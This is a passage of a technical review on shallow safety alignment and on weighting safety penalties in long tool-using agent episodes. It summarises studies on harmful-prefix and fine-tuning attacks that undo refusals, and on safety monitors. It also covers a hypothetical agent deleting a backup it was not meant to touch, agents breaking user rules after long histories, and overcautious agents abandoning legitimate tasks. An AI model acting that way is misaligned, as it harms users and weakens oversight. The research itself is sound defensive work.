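This research grew out of *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024), which compared aligned, or safety-trained, models with the base models they came from. On 330 harmful requests, the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The base model gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the requests. Starting its response with "I cannot" reduced this rate to 16.4 percent, and starting it with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1 percent. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only how a response opens.

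The aligned models seem to have learned this shortcut. In harmful answers, the KL divergence between aligned and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, with the divergence falling from about 1.8 to 0.5 within 20 tokens. The later tokens offered little protection. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1 percent of the time when its response already contained the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 percent of the time when it contained the first 40.

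Qi and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning doesn't fix this. The reward applies only to responses that the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never gets halfway through a harmful answer, so the later tokens receive almost no penalties and little training in that context, whatever their weight in the loss. Similarly, an agent that learns early in training not to take deletion rights could get little practice at holding them safely.

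### A loss that protects the opening

Further training can quickly undo safety that rests on a few tokens, even when the new data is harmless. After ten gradient steps on a summarization dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses had risen from 1.5 to 22.1 percent. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that limits changes at those positions:

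$$-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the training example's token at position $t$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gradient is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with each token's term multiplied by

$$\omega_t = \frac{2}{1+r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the aligned model. At the start of training $r_t = 1$, so every token has a weight of 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more probable, its weight falls, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues also derive this loss from a reinforcement learning objective in which $\beta_t$ is the strength of the KL penalty at position $t$.

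They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The last three columns give a token's weight after its probability has grown by the factor shown.

| Position | $\beta_t$ | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 6 and later | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

At positions 2 to 5, learning nearly stops once a token has become ten times as probable. From position 6 on, the loss is close to ordinary fine-tuning.

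The next table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful examples were 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses 1.5 percent of the time.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses, standard loss | Harmful responses, weighted loss | Task score, standard loss | Task score, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
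| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The weights preserved most of the model's safety and reduced task performance only slightly, except in mathematics, where it fell further. Training a Gemma model on the harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses to 81.6 percent with the standard loss and 1.9 percent with the weighted loss, and the weighted loss didn't lower its mathematics score.

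The weighted loss did less well in a later comparison. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 mathematics problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. On one set of harmful requests, the weighted loss reduced harmful responses only from 94.5 to 80.0 percent, though on another it reduced them from 71.3 to 10.9 percent. The model's accuracy in mathematics was 56.0 percent with the weighted loss, compared with 81.7 percent with the standard loss and 56.6 percent before fine-tuning, so training on the problems with the weighted loss had not improved its accuracy. Qi and colleagues had used fewer harmful examples and a different judge, and they counted a response as harmful only if it received the worst of five grades.

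These weights would do little for the running example, because the deletion turn starts at token 7,801, where $\beta_t$ would be 0.1. A developer could restart the count in every turn, but the first five tokens of a response may only open a tool call, and the name of the file to delete would come later. If the aligned model is unsafe at turn 40, a large $\beta_t$ there would also have the same drawback as a KL penalty.

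### The harm horizon

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation for the concentration on early tokens. The paper is a theoretical preprint about single responses and reports no experiments. It assumes a function that gives each complete output $y$ a harm score from 0 to 1. After $t$ tokens, the expected harm is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t]$$

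where the model itself writes the rest of the output. This sequence is a martingale, which means that the average of $h_t$ over the possible next tokens equals $h_{t-1}$. A token can raise or lower the expected harm, but the change $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ averages to zero. The final score is the initial expectation plus all the changes:

$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T$$

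The policy gradient multiplies this score by the sum of the score functions $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$, which point in the direction that makes each token more probable. Most of the products cancel on average. A change in expected harm before position $t$ is already fixed when the model chooses token $t$, and the score function averages to zero over that choice. A change after position $t$ averages to zero whichever token the model chose. Only the products from the same position remain:

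$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The gradient at a position thus depends on how much the choice of token there affects the expected harm. In cost-critic terms, $\Delta_t$ is the undiscounted cost advantage.

Young calls the average of $\Delta_t^2$ the harm information at position $t$. The size of the gradient at that position can't exceed a constant times the square root of the harm information. The harm horizon is the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens fully determine the harm score. Every later position has zero harm information and contributes nothing to the gradient, so training gets no signal to change what follows the horizon.

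The exact version of this condition is hard to meet because every token remains possible, so harm is fully determined only if no continuation could change the score. Qi and colleagues found that the base model still gave harmful responses 16.4 percent of the time after "I cannot", so those two words don't determine whether a response is harmful. The approximate version, in which the tokens after the opening carry little information about harm and receive a weak gradient, is more realistic.

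Later tokens can still change when their gradient is zero, because all positions share the model's parameters and training on early tokens affects them too. Young proves that, beyond the horizon, these side effects are uncorrelated with harm. This leads to a testable prediction that an aligned model's late tokens may differ from the base model's without making the model more likely to stop a harmful answer. If so, a high KL divergence late in a response would not be evidence of safety.

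### Where the horizon falls in a long episode

In the running example, whether the deletion happens isn't settled until turn 40, so the exact gradient isn't zero at that turn. The table treats each turn as one action and counts a deletion as a harm of 1. Its last column shows how fast expected harm rises with the log-odds of the riskier choice.

| Turn | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Harm information | Gradient |
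|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 with the rights, 0 without | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 40, with the rights | 0.1 | 1 or 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 41 to 50 | 1 or 0 | no change | 0 | 0 |

Turn 40 has 95 percent of all the harm information, even though its figures include the half of episodes in which the agent never took the rights and nothing is at stake. Its gradient is only 1.8 times as large as the one for turn 10, although the advantage of deleting the backup is 18 times that of taking the rights. The gradients differ less than the advantages because the agent takes the rights half the time but rarely deletes the backup, and a rare action contributes little to the average gradient. If the agent deleted the backup in only one of every 1,000 episodes in which it had the rights, the gradient at turn 40 would fall to 0.0005.

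The horizon therefore falls at the decision that settles the harm, whether that comes early or late. If the agent schedules an unstoppable cleanup job at turn 10, the harm is settled then, even though the backup disappears at turn 40. The gradient is large at turn 10 and zero at later turns. Young's theorem implies that training on this harm score teaches the agent nothing about what to do after a deletion, such as reporting the loss, but it doesn't support the claim that safety training can't affect late actions. A developer can make actions after a deletion count by changing the score. If harm depends on whether the backup is missing at the end, restoring it at turn 45 matters, and the horizon moves to the last turn at which the agent can restore it.

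This extends the theory to agents. Young notes that harm horizons could span several exchanges in a conversation but leaves open how to assign credit between turns. The theorem also describes the exact average gradient, which PPO and GRPO only estimate, with the biases and noise described in the section on advantage estimation.

### Why confident text teaches little

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a second explanation, which doesn't depend on when harm is decided. It starts from the tendency of language models to continue a text the way it began. The paper calls a model autoregressively consistent on a dataset if, after some position $t_c$, the model gives every next token in the data a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Once a response opens with a refusal, such a model completes the refusal with high probability, even before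 safety training.

Tokens that the model already predicts have little effect on training. Lyu and colleagues prove that after $t_c$ the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the network's raw outputs. They show that this keeps supervised fine-tuning and DPO concentrated on early tokens over many gradient steps, provided that the steps are small enough. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the bound is $0.14C$. But in their measurements the probability of the next token settled at roughly 0.5, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which rules out nothing. Lyu and colleagues present these measurements as support for a softer version of their assumption.

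Late tokens get little gradient in this account because the model would write them anyway, whereas in Young's they get none because they can't change the harm. A third explanation, from Bach and colleagues, is that early tokens influence all later predictions, so parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while the signal for later tokens decays. They apply this to reinforcement learning as well as supervised training. Young's formula has no such decay with distance, so position alone doesn't weaken the signal, at least for the exact policy gradient.

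The account based on consistency does suggest a risk for agents. The gradient for a choice between two actions is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. If the agent holds the rights at turn 40 and deletes the backup with probability 0.1, this factor is 0.09. If it instead wrote a plan at turn 38 to remove old backups, and it follows such plans 99 percent of the time, the factor at turn 40 is only 0.0099. The expected harm also jumps when the agent writes the plan, so on both accounts training can have the most effect at turn 38.

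### Training a model to recover

If a model rarely produces harmful text during safety training, a developer can supply that text. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to write the refusal directly half of the time, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also trained it on its own responses to ordinary requests to preserve its other behavior.

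The experiment varied the maximum length of the harmful openings used in training to test how far the protection extended. The middle columns show how often the model continued harmfully after an opening of the given length, and the last column shows general helpfulness.

| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 51.8 |
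| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% | 50.9 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% | 50.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% | 50.1 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 49.5 |

Protection weakened beyond the trained depth but didn't disappear, and greater depth slightly reduced helpfulness. The longest opening, 160 tokens, is shorter than a single turn in the running example, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that has already worked for 40 turns.

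Recovery training has to match the position of the harmful text as well as its depth. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model to recover from 50 harmful tokens at the start of a response. The model then continued harmfully 9.0 percent of the time when harmful text of that length came at the start, but 22.3 percent when the text came later, after the model had begun to refuse. They next placed the harmful text at 32 random positions in each refusal and trained on the position from which the model was most likely to continue harmfully. This reduced the rate at later positions to 3.4 percent, while the rate at the start was 11.0 percent. Two other models also improved at later positions. These results suggest training agents to recover at many points in an episode, including turns that follow a long stretch of safe behavior.

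### A recovery penalty with position weights

Young turns the idea of recovery into an explicit penalty. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of recovery tokens, such as those that begin a refusal, and $Q$ a collection of harmful texts. The objective adds a charge at every position for failing to recover:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-P_\theta(y_t\in\mathcal{R}\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

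The factor $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, sets how quickly it fades with position. Because the harmful text comes from $Q$, the model receives this signal even if it would never write such text itself. If the base model recovers with probability $p_0$, the best policy beyond the harm horizon recovers with probability

$$P^*(\mathcal{R}) = \sigma\big(\text{logit}(p_0)+\mu\gamma^{t-1}\big)$$

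The penalty multiplies the odds of recovery by $e^{\mu\gamma^{t-1}}$. The table shows the result for $p_0$ = 1 percent and $\mu = 5$. The last row is for the first token of the deletion turn.

| Position | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 6% | 48% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 6% | 60% |
| 7,801 | 1% | 1% | 60% |

A fading weight brings back the problem the penalty was meant to solve. If each turn counted as one position, recovery at turn 40 would be 2 percent with $\gamma = 0.95$, 23 percent with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 60 percent with $\gamma = 1$. Since $\gamma$ can't exceed 1, the objective never gives a late position more weight than an early one.

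A higher chance of recovery requires a larger departure from the base model. Raising the probability of recovery from 1 to 60 percent takes 2.1 nats of KL divergence at that position, while raising it to 6 percent takes 0.06. With $\gamma = 1$, the divergence over 100 positions of harmful text adds up to about 209 nats, twice the total for the whole 10,000-token episode in the section on KL penalties. The penalty must also be stronger when the base model is very unlikely to recover. If the base probability is one in a million, even a 50 percent chance of recovery requires $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to be about 13.8.

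These figures treat each harmful text separately. The full objective applies the KL penalty only to text that the model itself tends to write, so if the model rarely produces harmful text, learning to recover from it adds little to that penalty. Young shows that the effective recovery penalty is then stronger by a factor of the text's probability in $Q$ divided by its probability under the model.

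The penalty also rewards particular tokens regardless of what follows them. Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which can begin a refusal but also many other sentences. A model could get part of the reward by writing such a token and then continuing with the harmful answer.

### Weighting tokens instead of positions

Wang and colleagues choose the tokens to protect based on their identity instead of their position. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to harmful requests and compared its token probabilities with those of its base model. They called the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, on average, safety tokens. These include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma. Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut the rate of harmful responses from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, and blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5 percent. The same changes to random tokens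 had almost no effect.

PACT fine-tunes a model on its task and uses a KL penalty to keep the probabilities of safety tokens close to those of the aligned model. The penalty gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities rose more during safety training. On the mathematics test where the position weights did poorly, the model trained with PACT gave harmful responses 29.5 percent of the time and had an accuracy of 80.9 percent.

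Another test added the parts of the method one at a time while training a model to classify news articles, again with 10 percent harmful data.

| Version | Harmful responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on all tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Only on safety tokens | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Weighted by importance | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Aligned model's view without the request added | 10.5% | 88.7% |
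| That view fades at later positions | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Most of the improvement in this experiment came from changing the reference, which mattered far more than weighting by position. An aligned model given a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer may itself become less likely to refuse, so PACT mixes in the probabilities the model gives without the request. Fading out this correction at later positions slightly reduced harmful responses on one of the two other safety tests but increased them on the other.

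In harmful contexts, Bach and colleagues train the model with a penalty on the tokens that the base model favors most relative to the aligned model, at any position. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share of responses that turned harmful after a harmful opening fell from 23.0 to 0.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for Qi and colleagues' recovery training. The tokens that the base model favored were mostly punctuation and formatting, so the method works by moving the model's style away from the base model's rather than by blocking harmful words.

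Selecting tokens would be harder for an agent. Words such as "cannot" mark a refusal in almost any conversation, but a command that deletes a backup may use the same tokens as one that deletes a temporary file, except for the file name. In some cases, the two can be told apart only by something the agent read 30 turns earlier.

### Raising the weight of late turns

None of these experiments trains an agent over many turns, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a larger weight for late turns would help. In the running example, a developer could apply such a weight by tripling either the safety cost or the loss from turn 30 onward.

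Tripling the penalty from turn 30 onward makes the deletion at turn 40 count as 3. This triples the gradient against the deletion, from 0.045 to 0.135, and the gradient against taking the rights at turn 10, from 0.025 to 0.075. But the same deletion would carry a penalty of 1 at turn 29 and 3 at turn 30, so the agent would have a reason to delete the backup before turn 30. Discounting has the opposite effect, because it rewards the agent for delaying harm.

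Tripling the loss on late turns strengthens the signal at turn 40 but leaves the signal at turn 10 unchanged. It also triples the task-reward signal on those late turns. In GRPO, it would increase the penalty wrongly assigned to the harmless turns after the deletion. Like updates that omit the outer discount factor, the weighted updates need not follow the gradient of any single objective.

Either kind of weight increases the effect of the monitor's errors. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one in 20 legitimate file operations. With a penalty of 1, such an operation loses 0.05 of reward on average, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. With a penalty of 3, it must raise the chance by more than 15 points. An agent trained this way may avoid necessary work late in a task while doing the same work freely at turn 20.

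Recovery training carries a related risk. Young warns that refusing partway through a response can be worse than completing it with added context. The damage can be greater when an agent stops halfway through a task such as moving a database, because the data may be left in two incomplete copies. The right recovery may be to undo the last step, or to finish it and then ask the user. General benchmarks may not reveal excessive caution, so a developer would need to measure how often the agent abandons legitimate tasks, separately for early and late turns. Han's limit on refusals of legitimate requests could serve as a second constraint.

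If harm can occur at any turn, position is a poor basis for weighting the safety loss. A developer could attach the extra weight to a condition, such as the agent having deletion rights and its next command being one that would remove files. The weight would apply at turn 4 as well as turn 40, and the agent would gain nothing by changing the timing. This approach is close to the state-dependent multiplier of Ma and colleagues, and it also depends on a person or a trained critic recognizing the dangerous state.

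## Safety penalties in the training of tool-using language models

Several groups have trained tool-using agents for safety, but their main results don't show whether the training works late in an episode. Three recent studies put the safety signal in the reward, and a fourth teaches safety through demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Unlike SafeVLA and SafeDojo, which are for robots, none of the four treats harm as a separate cost with its own limit.

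### Checking tool calls and refusals

A simple approach is to write a rule for each kind of request. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for carrying out benign requests directly, refusing malicious ones without calling a tool, and asking the user before a sensitive action. Leaving out the formatting checks, the reward for a sensitive request is

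$$R_{\text{sensitive}} = \mathbb{1}\big[C \wedge \big((y=1 \wedge A) \vee (y=0 \wedge \neg A)\big)\big]$$

where $C$ means that the agent asks for confirmation, $A$ that it then acts, and $y$ is 1 if the user approves. During training, a simulated user answers at random.

The method multiplies this reward by formatting checks that can reduce it to 0. An agent that deletes the backup without asking gets 0, and so does one that behaves safely but leaves a reasoning tag unclosed. Training computes a reward for each step and normalizes returns over the batch, so a 0 counts against the agent when other responses earn 1. The paper doesn't state a discount factor or episode length, so it is unclear how much a 0 at turn 40 would affect turn 10.

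Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, use a more detailed reward with four parts: the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, the final response and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as a tool that the agent must not call. Programs check all the criteria except refusal, which a judge model assesses. If $p_i$ is the weighted share of criteria met in part $i$, the reward for the episode is

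$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2p_i - 1)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For sensitive tasks, the weights are 2.5 for tool choice, 2.0 for arguments, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness. An agent that fails every tool criterion but meets all the others scores 0.41, the same as an agent that is perfectly safe but fails every helpfulness criterion. The criteria cover tool calls anywhere in the episode, but they are combined into one number, so GRPO treats these two episodes the same. It also gives every token in an episode the same advantage.

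An episode cut off by the token limit gets a fixed score of −0.5. Unlike overlong filtering, this keeps the episode in the loss, but a deletion before the cutoff doesn't increase the penalty. An episode that fails every criterion would score −1 if it finished, so running out of tokens after a violation can improve the score.

The training episodes had at most 4 turns of 1,024 tokens each. In the running example, the deletion comes 30 turns after the agent takes the rights, a gap that can't occur in episodes this short.

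Loye and colleagues also trained their models with a rule-based reward adapted from Sha and colleagues. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the average risk score over four safety tests fell from 52.7 to 24.2 with the rules and to 15.9 with the four-part reward. Another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lost the ability to call tools in all three training runs with the rules but kept it with the four-part reward. Overall safety fell by 5.7 points without the score for tool choice and by 12.0 without the score for the final response. The relative importance of these two scores might differ in longer episodes, where more of the harm can happen before the final response.

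### Ranking whole episodes

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, argue that a single safety score hides when an agent went wrong. An agent that refuses a harmful instruction at once may score the same as one that follows it for several steps and then aborts. In their method, MOSAIC, a language model instead compares complete episodes of the same task in pairs. The reward for episode $i$ in a group of four is

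$$R_i = \sum_{j \ne i} P(i,j) + r_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

where $P(i,j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers episode $i$ to episode $j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The formatting reward is between 0 and 2, and the length penalty applies to turns of more than 400 tokens. GRPO then turns the totals into advantages.

Suppose the judge compares four episodes of the running example with the same formatting and length scores. The table shows how its ranking differs from the ranking under a reward of +1 for success and −1 for the deletion.

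| Episode | Total with penalty | Advantage | Wins in comparisons | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes without taking deletion rights | 1 | +1 | 3 | +1.41 |
| Takes the rights, deletes nothing | 1 | +1 | 2 | +0.47 |
| Takes the rights, deletes the backup | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.94 |
| Takes the rights, deletes the backup | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.94 |

If the judge notices that the agent took rights it didn't need, the ranking favors episodes in which it didn't take them, even if taking them caused no harm. The penalty can't distinguish between these episodes. A ranking can also provide a signal when every episode contains a violation, as long as the judge considers some violations worse than others.

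However, the second episode still gets a positive advantage because two others were worse, so training reinforces all its tokens, including those that took the rights. Likewise, if an agent aborts late and the other episodes in its group complete the harm, training reinforces the unsafe steps before the abort as well as the abort. The judge can take timing into account when it ranks episodes, but GRPO doesn't pass this information on to individual turns.

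Agarwal and colleagues compared the ranking with a judge that rated one episode at a time. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the ranking had a lower harm score on AgentHarm, a set of malicious requests (0.09 compared with 0.14), and refused more of those requests (87 percent compared with 79). The researchers attribute the difference to timing, but they didn't measure how early the agents refused. The two methods also differed in how finely they scored episodes, since the judge of single episodes could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The judge's instructions may matter too, since they included the rule that an agent should refuse harmful tasks "straight away".

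In one training run, the judge also ranked the episode presented first higher in about 60 percent of comparisons. Randomizing the order cancels this bias on average but leaves noise in the rewards.

### Safety from demonstrations

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained an agent to operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They first trained it on 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, 460 demonstrations in which the agent avoids a hazard such as a phishing page and still finishes the task, and 81 refusals. They then used reinforcement learning on 961 other tasks and rewarded only task completion.

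This second stage gives each episode equal weight, however many steps it has. If episode $i$ has reward $r_i$ and $T_i$ steps, and $\bar r$ is the average reward in its group, each step gets the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{T_i}$$

The loss then averages over the tokens within each step. The formula has no discount and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The study doesn't use a safety penalty at this stage, but the formula shows how one would be weighted. If one of eight successful episodes contains a deletion with a penalty of 1, its advantage before division by episode length is −0.875. The deletion step gets −0.175 in a 5-step episode and −0.0175 in a 50-step episode. Because episodes are weighted equally, each action in a long episode gets less weight. Like *DAPO*'s filter, the method also discards groups with equal rewards, so it would discard this group, including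 the deletion, if the reward measured only success.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with up to 50 steps, from 49.7 to 54.2 percent. On OS-BLIND, where ordinary instructions can lead to harm, the share of attacks the agent avoided fell slightly, from 66.3 to 64.3 percent. The agent therefore kept most of its learned safety through a training stage that didn't reward it, though longer training could reduce it further.

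The 81 refusals were essential, since without them the model trained only on demonstrations avoided 13.0 percent of attacks. But OS-BLIND also counts an attack as avoided if the agent fails at the task, so the score doesn't measure safe completion.

### What the results measure

The table gives results for one model of 7 to 9 billion parameters from each study, before and after all training. Lower is better for every safety measure.

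| Study | Safety signal | Safety measure | Task measure | Main safety results by position in the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | Rules, computed per step | Injection attacks that succeed: 36.8 → 28.3 | Correct tool calls: 95.3 → 91.3 | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Ranking of whole episodes | Harm score: 0.18 → 0.09 | Benign tasks completed: 90% → 84% | No |
| Loye and colleagues | Four-part score per episode | Average risk: 52.7 → 15.9 | Correct tool calls: 83.7 → 79.5 | No |
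| Kang and colleagues | Demonstrations; none in reinforcement learning | Attacks that succeed: 95.0% → 35.7% | Desktop tasks completed: 41.8% → 54.2% | No |

The studies use different tests, so the methods can't be ranked from the table. The results also vary between models. Training with MOSAIC made Phi-4, a cautious model, more willing to do benign tasks, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. Sha and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model resisted attacks better, but its score for correct tool calls fell from 95.5 to 67.3.

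Sha and colleagues trained some models only on threats in the user's request, which comes at the start of an episode, and tested them on malicious instructions in tool output, which arrives after the agent has begun working. The success rate of these later attacks fell from 36.8% to 26.7% with the smaller model but rose from 12.4% to 51.4% with the larger one. Safety learned at the start of an episode may therefore not carry over to later steps, although the two kinds of attack differ in more than timing.

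### Judging the episode or the step

A judge that sees the whole episode can detect harm that isn't apparent from any single action. It can connect a cleanup job scheduled at turn 10 with a backup missing at turn 40, or recognize that several individually harmless commands together exposed private data. It has to examine the actions as well as the outcome, because an agent can cause harm and then restore the original state. For this reason, Kang and colleagues checked for hazards after every step when they selected demonstrations.

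Judging whole episodes makes blame imprecise. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain this in *StepSafe* for a monitor, a separate model that decides before each of an agent's actions whether to let it continue, ask for clarification or stop it. If the monitor misses a violation at turn 40, a reward for the whole episode also penalizes its correct decisions at turns 1 to 9.

The training method scores each decision separately and compares it only with other decisions made after the same history. It gives safe steps and steps that call for intervention equal total weight, because the many routine steps would otherwise dominate training.

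This precision depends on detailed labels. For each unsafe episode, an annotating model marks the step where the risk becomes visible, the step that breaks the rule and the last step at which stopping would prevent the harm. In the running example, the risk becomes visible at turn 10 and the last chance to stop is turn 40. But annotators could disagree about whether the violation is the deletion or taking the rights. The choice changes the monitor's scores at turn 20:

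| Step labeled as the violation | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 40, deleting the backup | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Turn 10, taking the rights | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |

With one label, training rewards the monitor for asking at turn 20. With the other, it penalizes the same decision.

The resulting 4-billion-parameter monitor scored 53.0 on a measure that adds the percentage of unsafe cases caught to the percentage of safe cases allowed and subtracts 100. The comparison score among open-source monitors was 46.2. Gu and colleagues trained the monitor, not the agent, so the result doesn't show that step-level penalties make agents safer.

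Detailed criteria for whole episodes can be unreliable too. Loye and colleagues compared scores from GPT-5.1's criteria with scores from a version that people had corrected. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores differed by an average of 0.07 for harmful tasks but 0.19 for sensitive ones, where the right action depends more on context.

When several actions together cause harm and no single turn is clearly at fault, judging the whole episode is still safer than guessing which turn to blame.

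### Rules stated early and broken late

An agent can also cause harm late in a task because it no longer follows a rule it was given much earlier. Shen, Zhang and colleagues tested this without attackers or malicious requests in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to resume, and the agent starts deleting emails without approval.

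Their benchmark has 103 such scenarios, each in four versions. The history before the task resumes is short or long, and the user either repeats the rule when it resumes or doesn't. The long histories have about 6,000 tokens over 56 to 160 turns. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, averaged over five runs.

| History | Rule repeated | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
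| Short | yes | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Short | no | 90.3% | 1.0% |
| Long | yes | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| Long | no | 76.3% | 12.4% |

Unsafe completions became common only when the history was long and the user didn't repeat the rule. Shen and colleagues count a failure as a GHOST event if, after a long history, the agent completes the task unsafely without the rule repeated but safely with it. This happened in 11.5 percent of matched pairs with GPT-5.5 (95 percent interval 6.4 to 17.1) and in 6.8 to 27.8 percent with the other six models.

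The paper also proves a theorem about how such risks accumulate. Suppose that at the $k$-th opportunity to break a rule, an agent that has been safe so far breaks it with probability at least $\epsilon_k$, whatever happened before. The chance that it is still safe after $n$ opportunities is then at most

$$(1-\epsilon_1)(1-\epsilon_2)\cdots(1-\epsilon_n) \le e^{-(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2+\dots+\epsilon_n)}$$

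If the sum grows without limit, the agent eventually breaks the rule with probability one. If the risk at each opportunity is at least $\epsilon$, the chance of a violation within $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. This is the earlier formula for a fixed risk per turn, but the theorem holds even if violations are not independent.

The theorem requires a risk that persists. If the risk is 5 percent at the first opportunity and halves each time, the total chance of a violation never exceeds 10 percent. The measured 11.5 percent is an average over scenarios, so it can't serve as $\epsilon$, which is the minimum risk after any safe history. The theorem also applies to opportunities rather than turns, and a 50-turn episode may offer only a few chances to delete a backup.

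These failures don't by themselves show that a safety penalty was too weak in training. Even after a long history, the same model with the same parameters completed only 1.0 percent of tasks unsafely when the user repeated the rule. It could follow the rule but often failed to recall or apply it. Automatically repeating stored rules, with no further training, reduced GHOST events from 27.8 to 3.7 percent in Qwen3.5-4B, which had the highest rate. Combining the repeated rules with a check on actions before they run left no GHOST events in the GPT-5.5 tests.

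A weak penalty could still contribute, because training that penalized late violations of early rules might have taught the model to look for those rules. Shen and colleagues didn't vary the training, so their experiment can't test this.

Some forgetting also comes from the software around the model. The desktop agent that Kang and colleagues trained keeps the user's instruction and a short record of its actions, but only a few recent screenshots. A warning that appeared on screen at turn 10 would be gone by turn 40 unless the agent had written it down. Since the agent can't reread it by then, a penalty at turn 40 would have to be credited back to turn 10 to make the agent more likely to record the warning.
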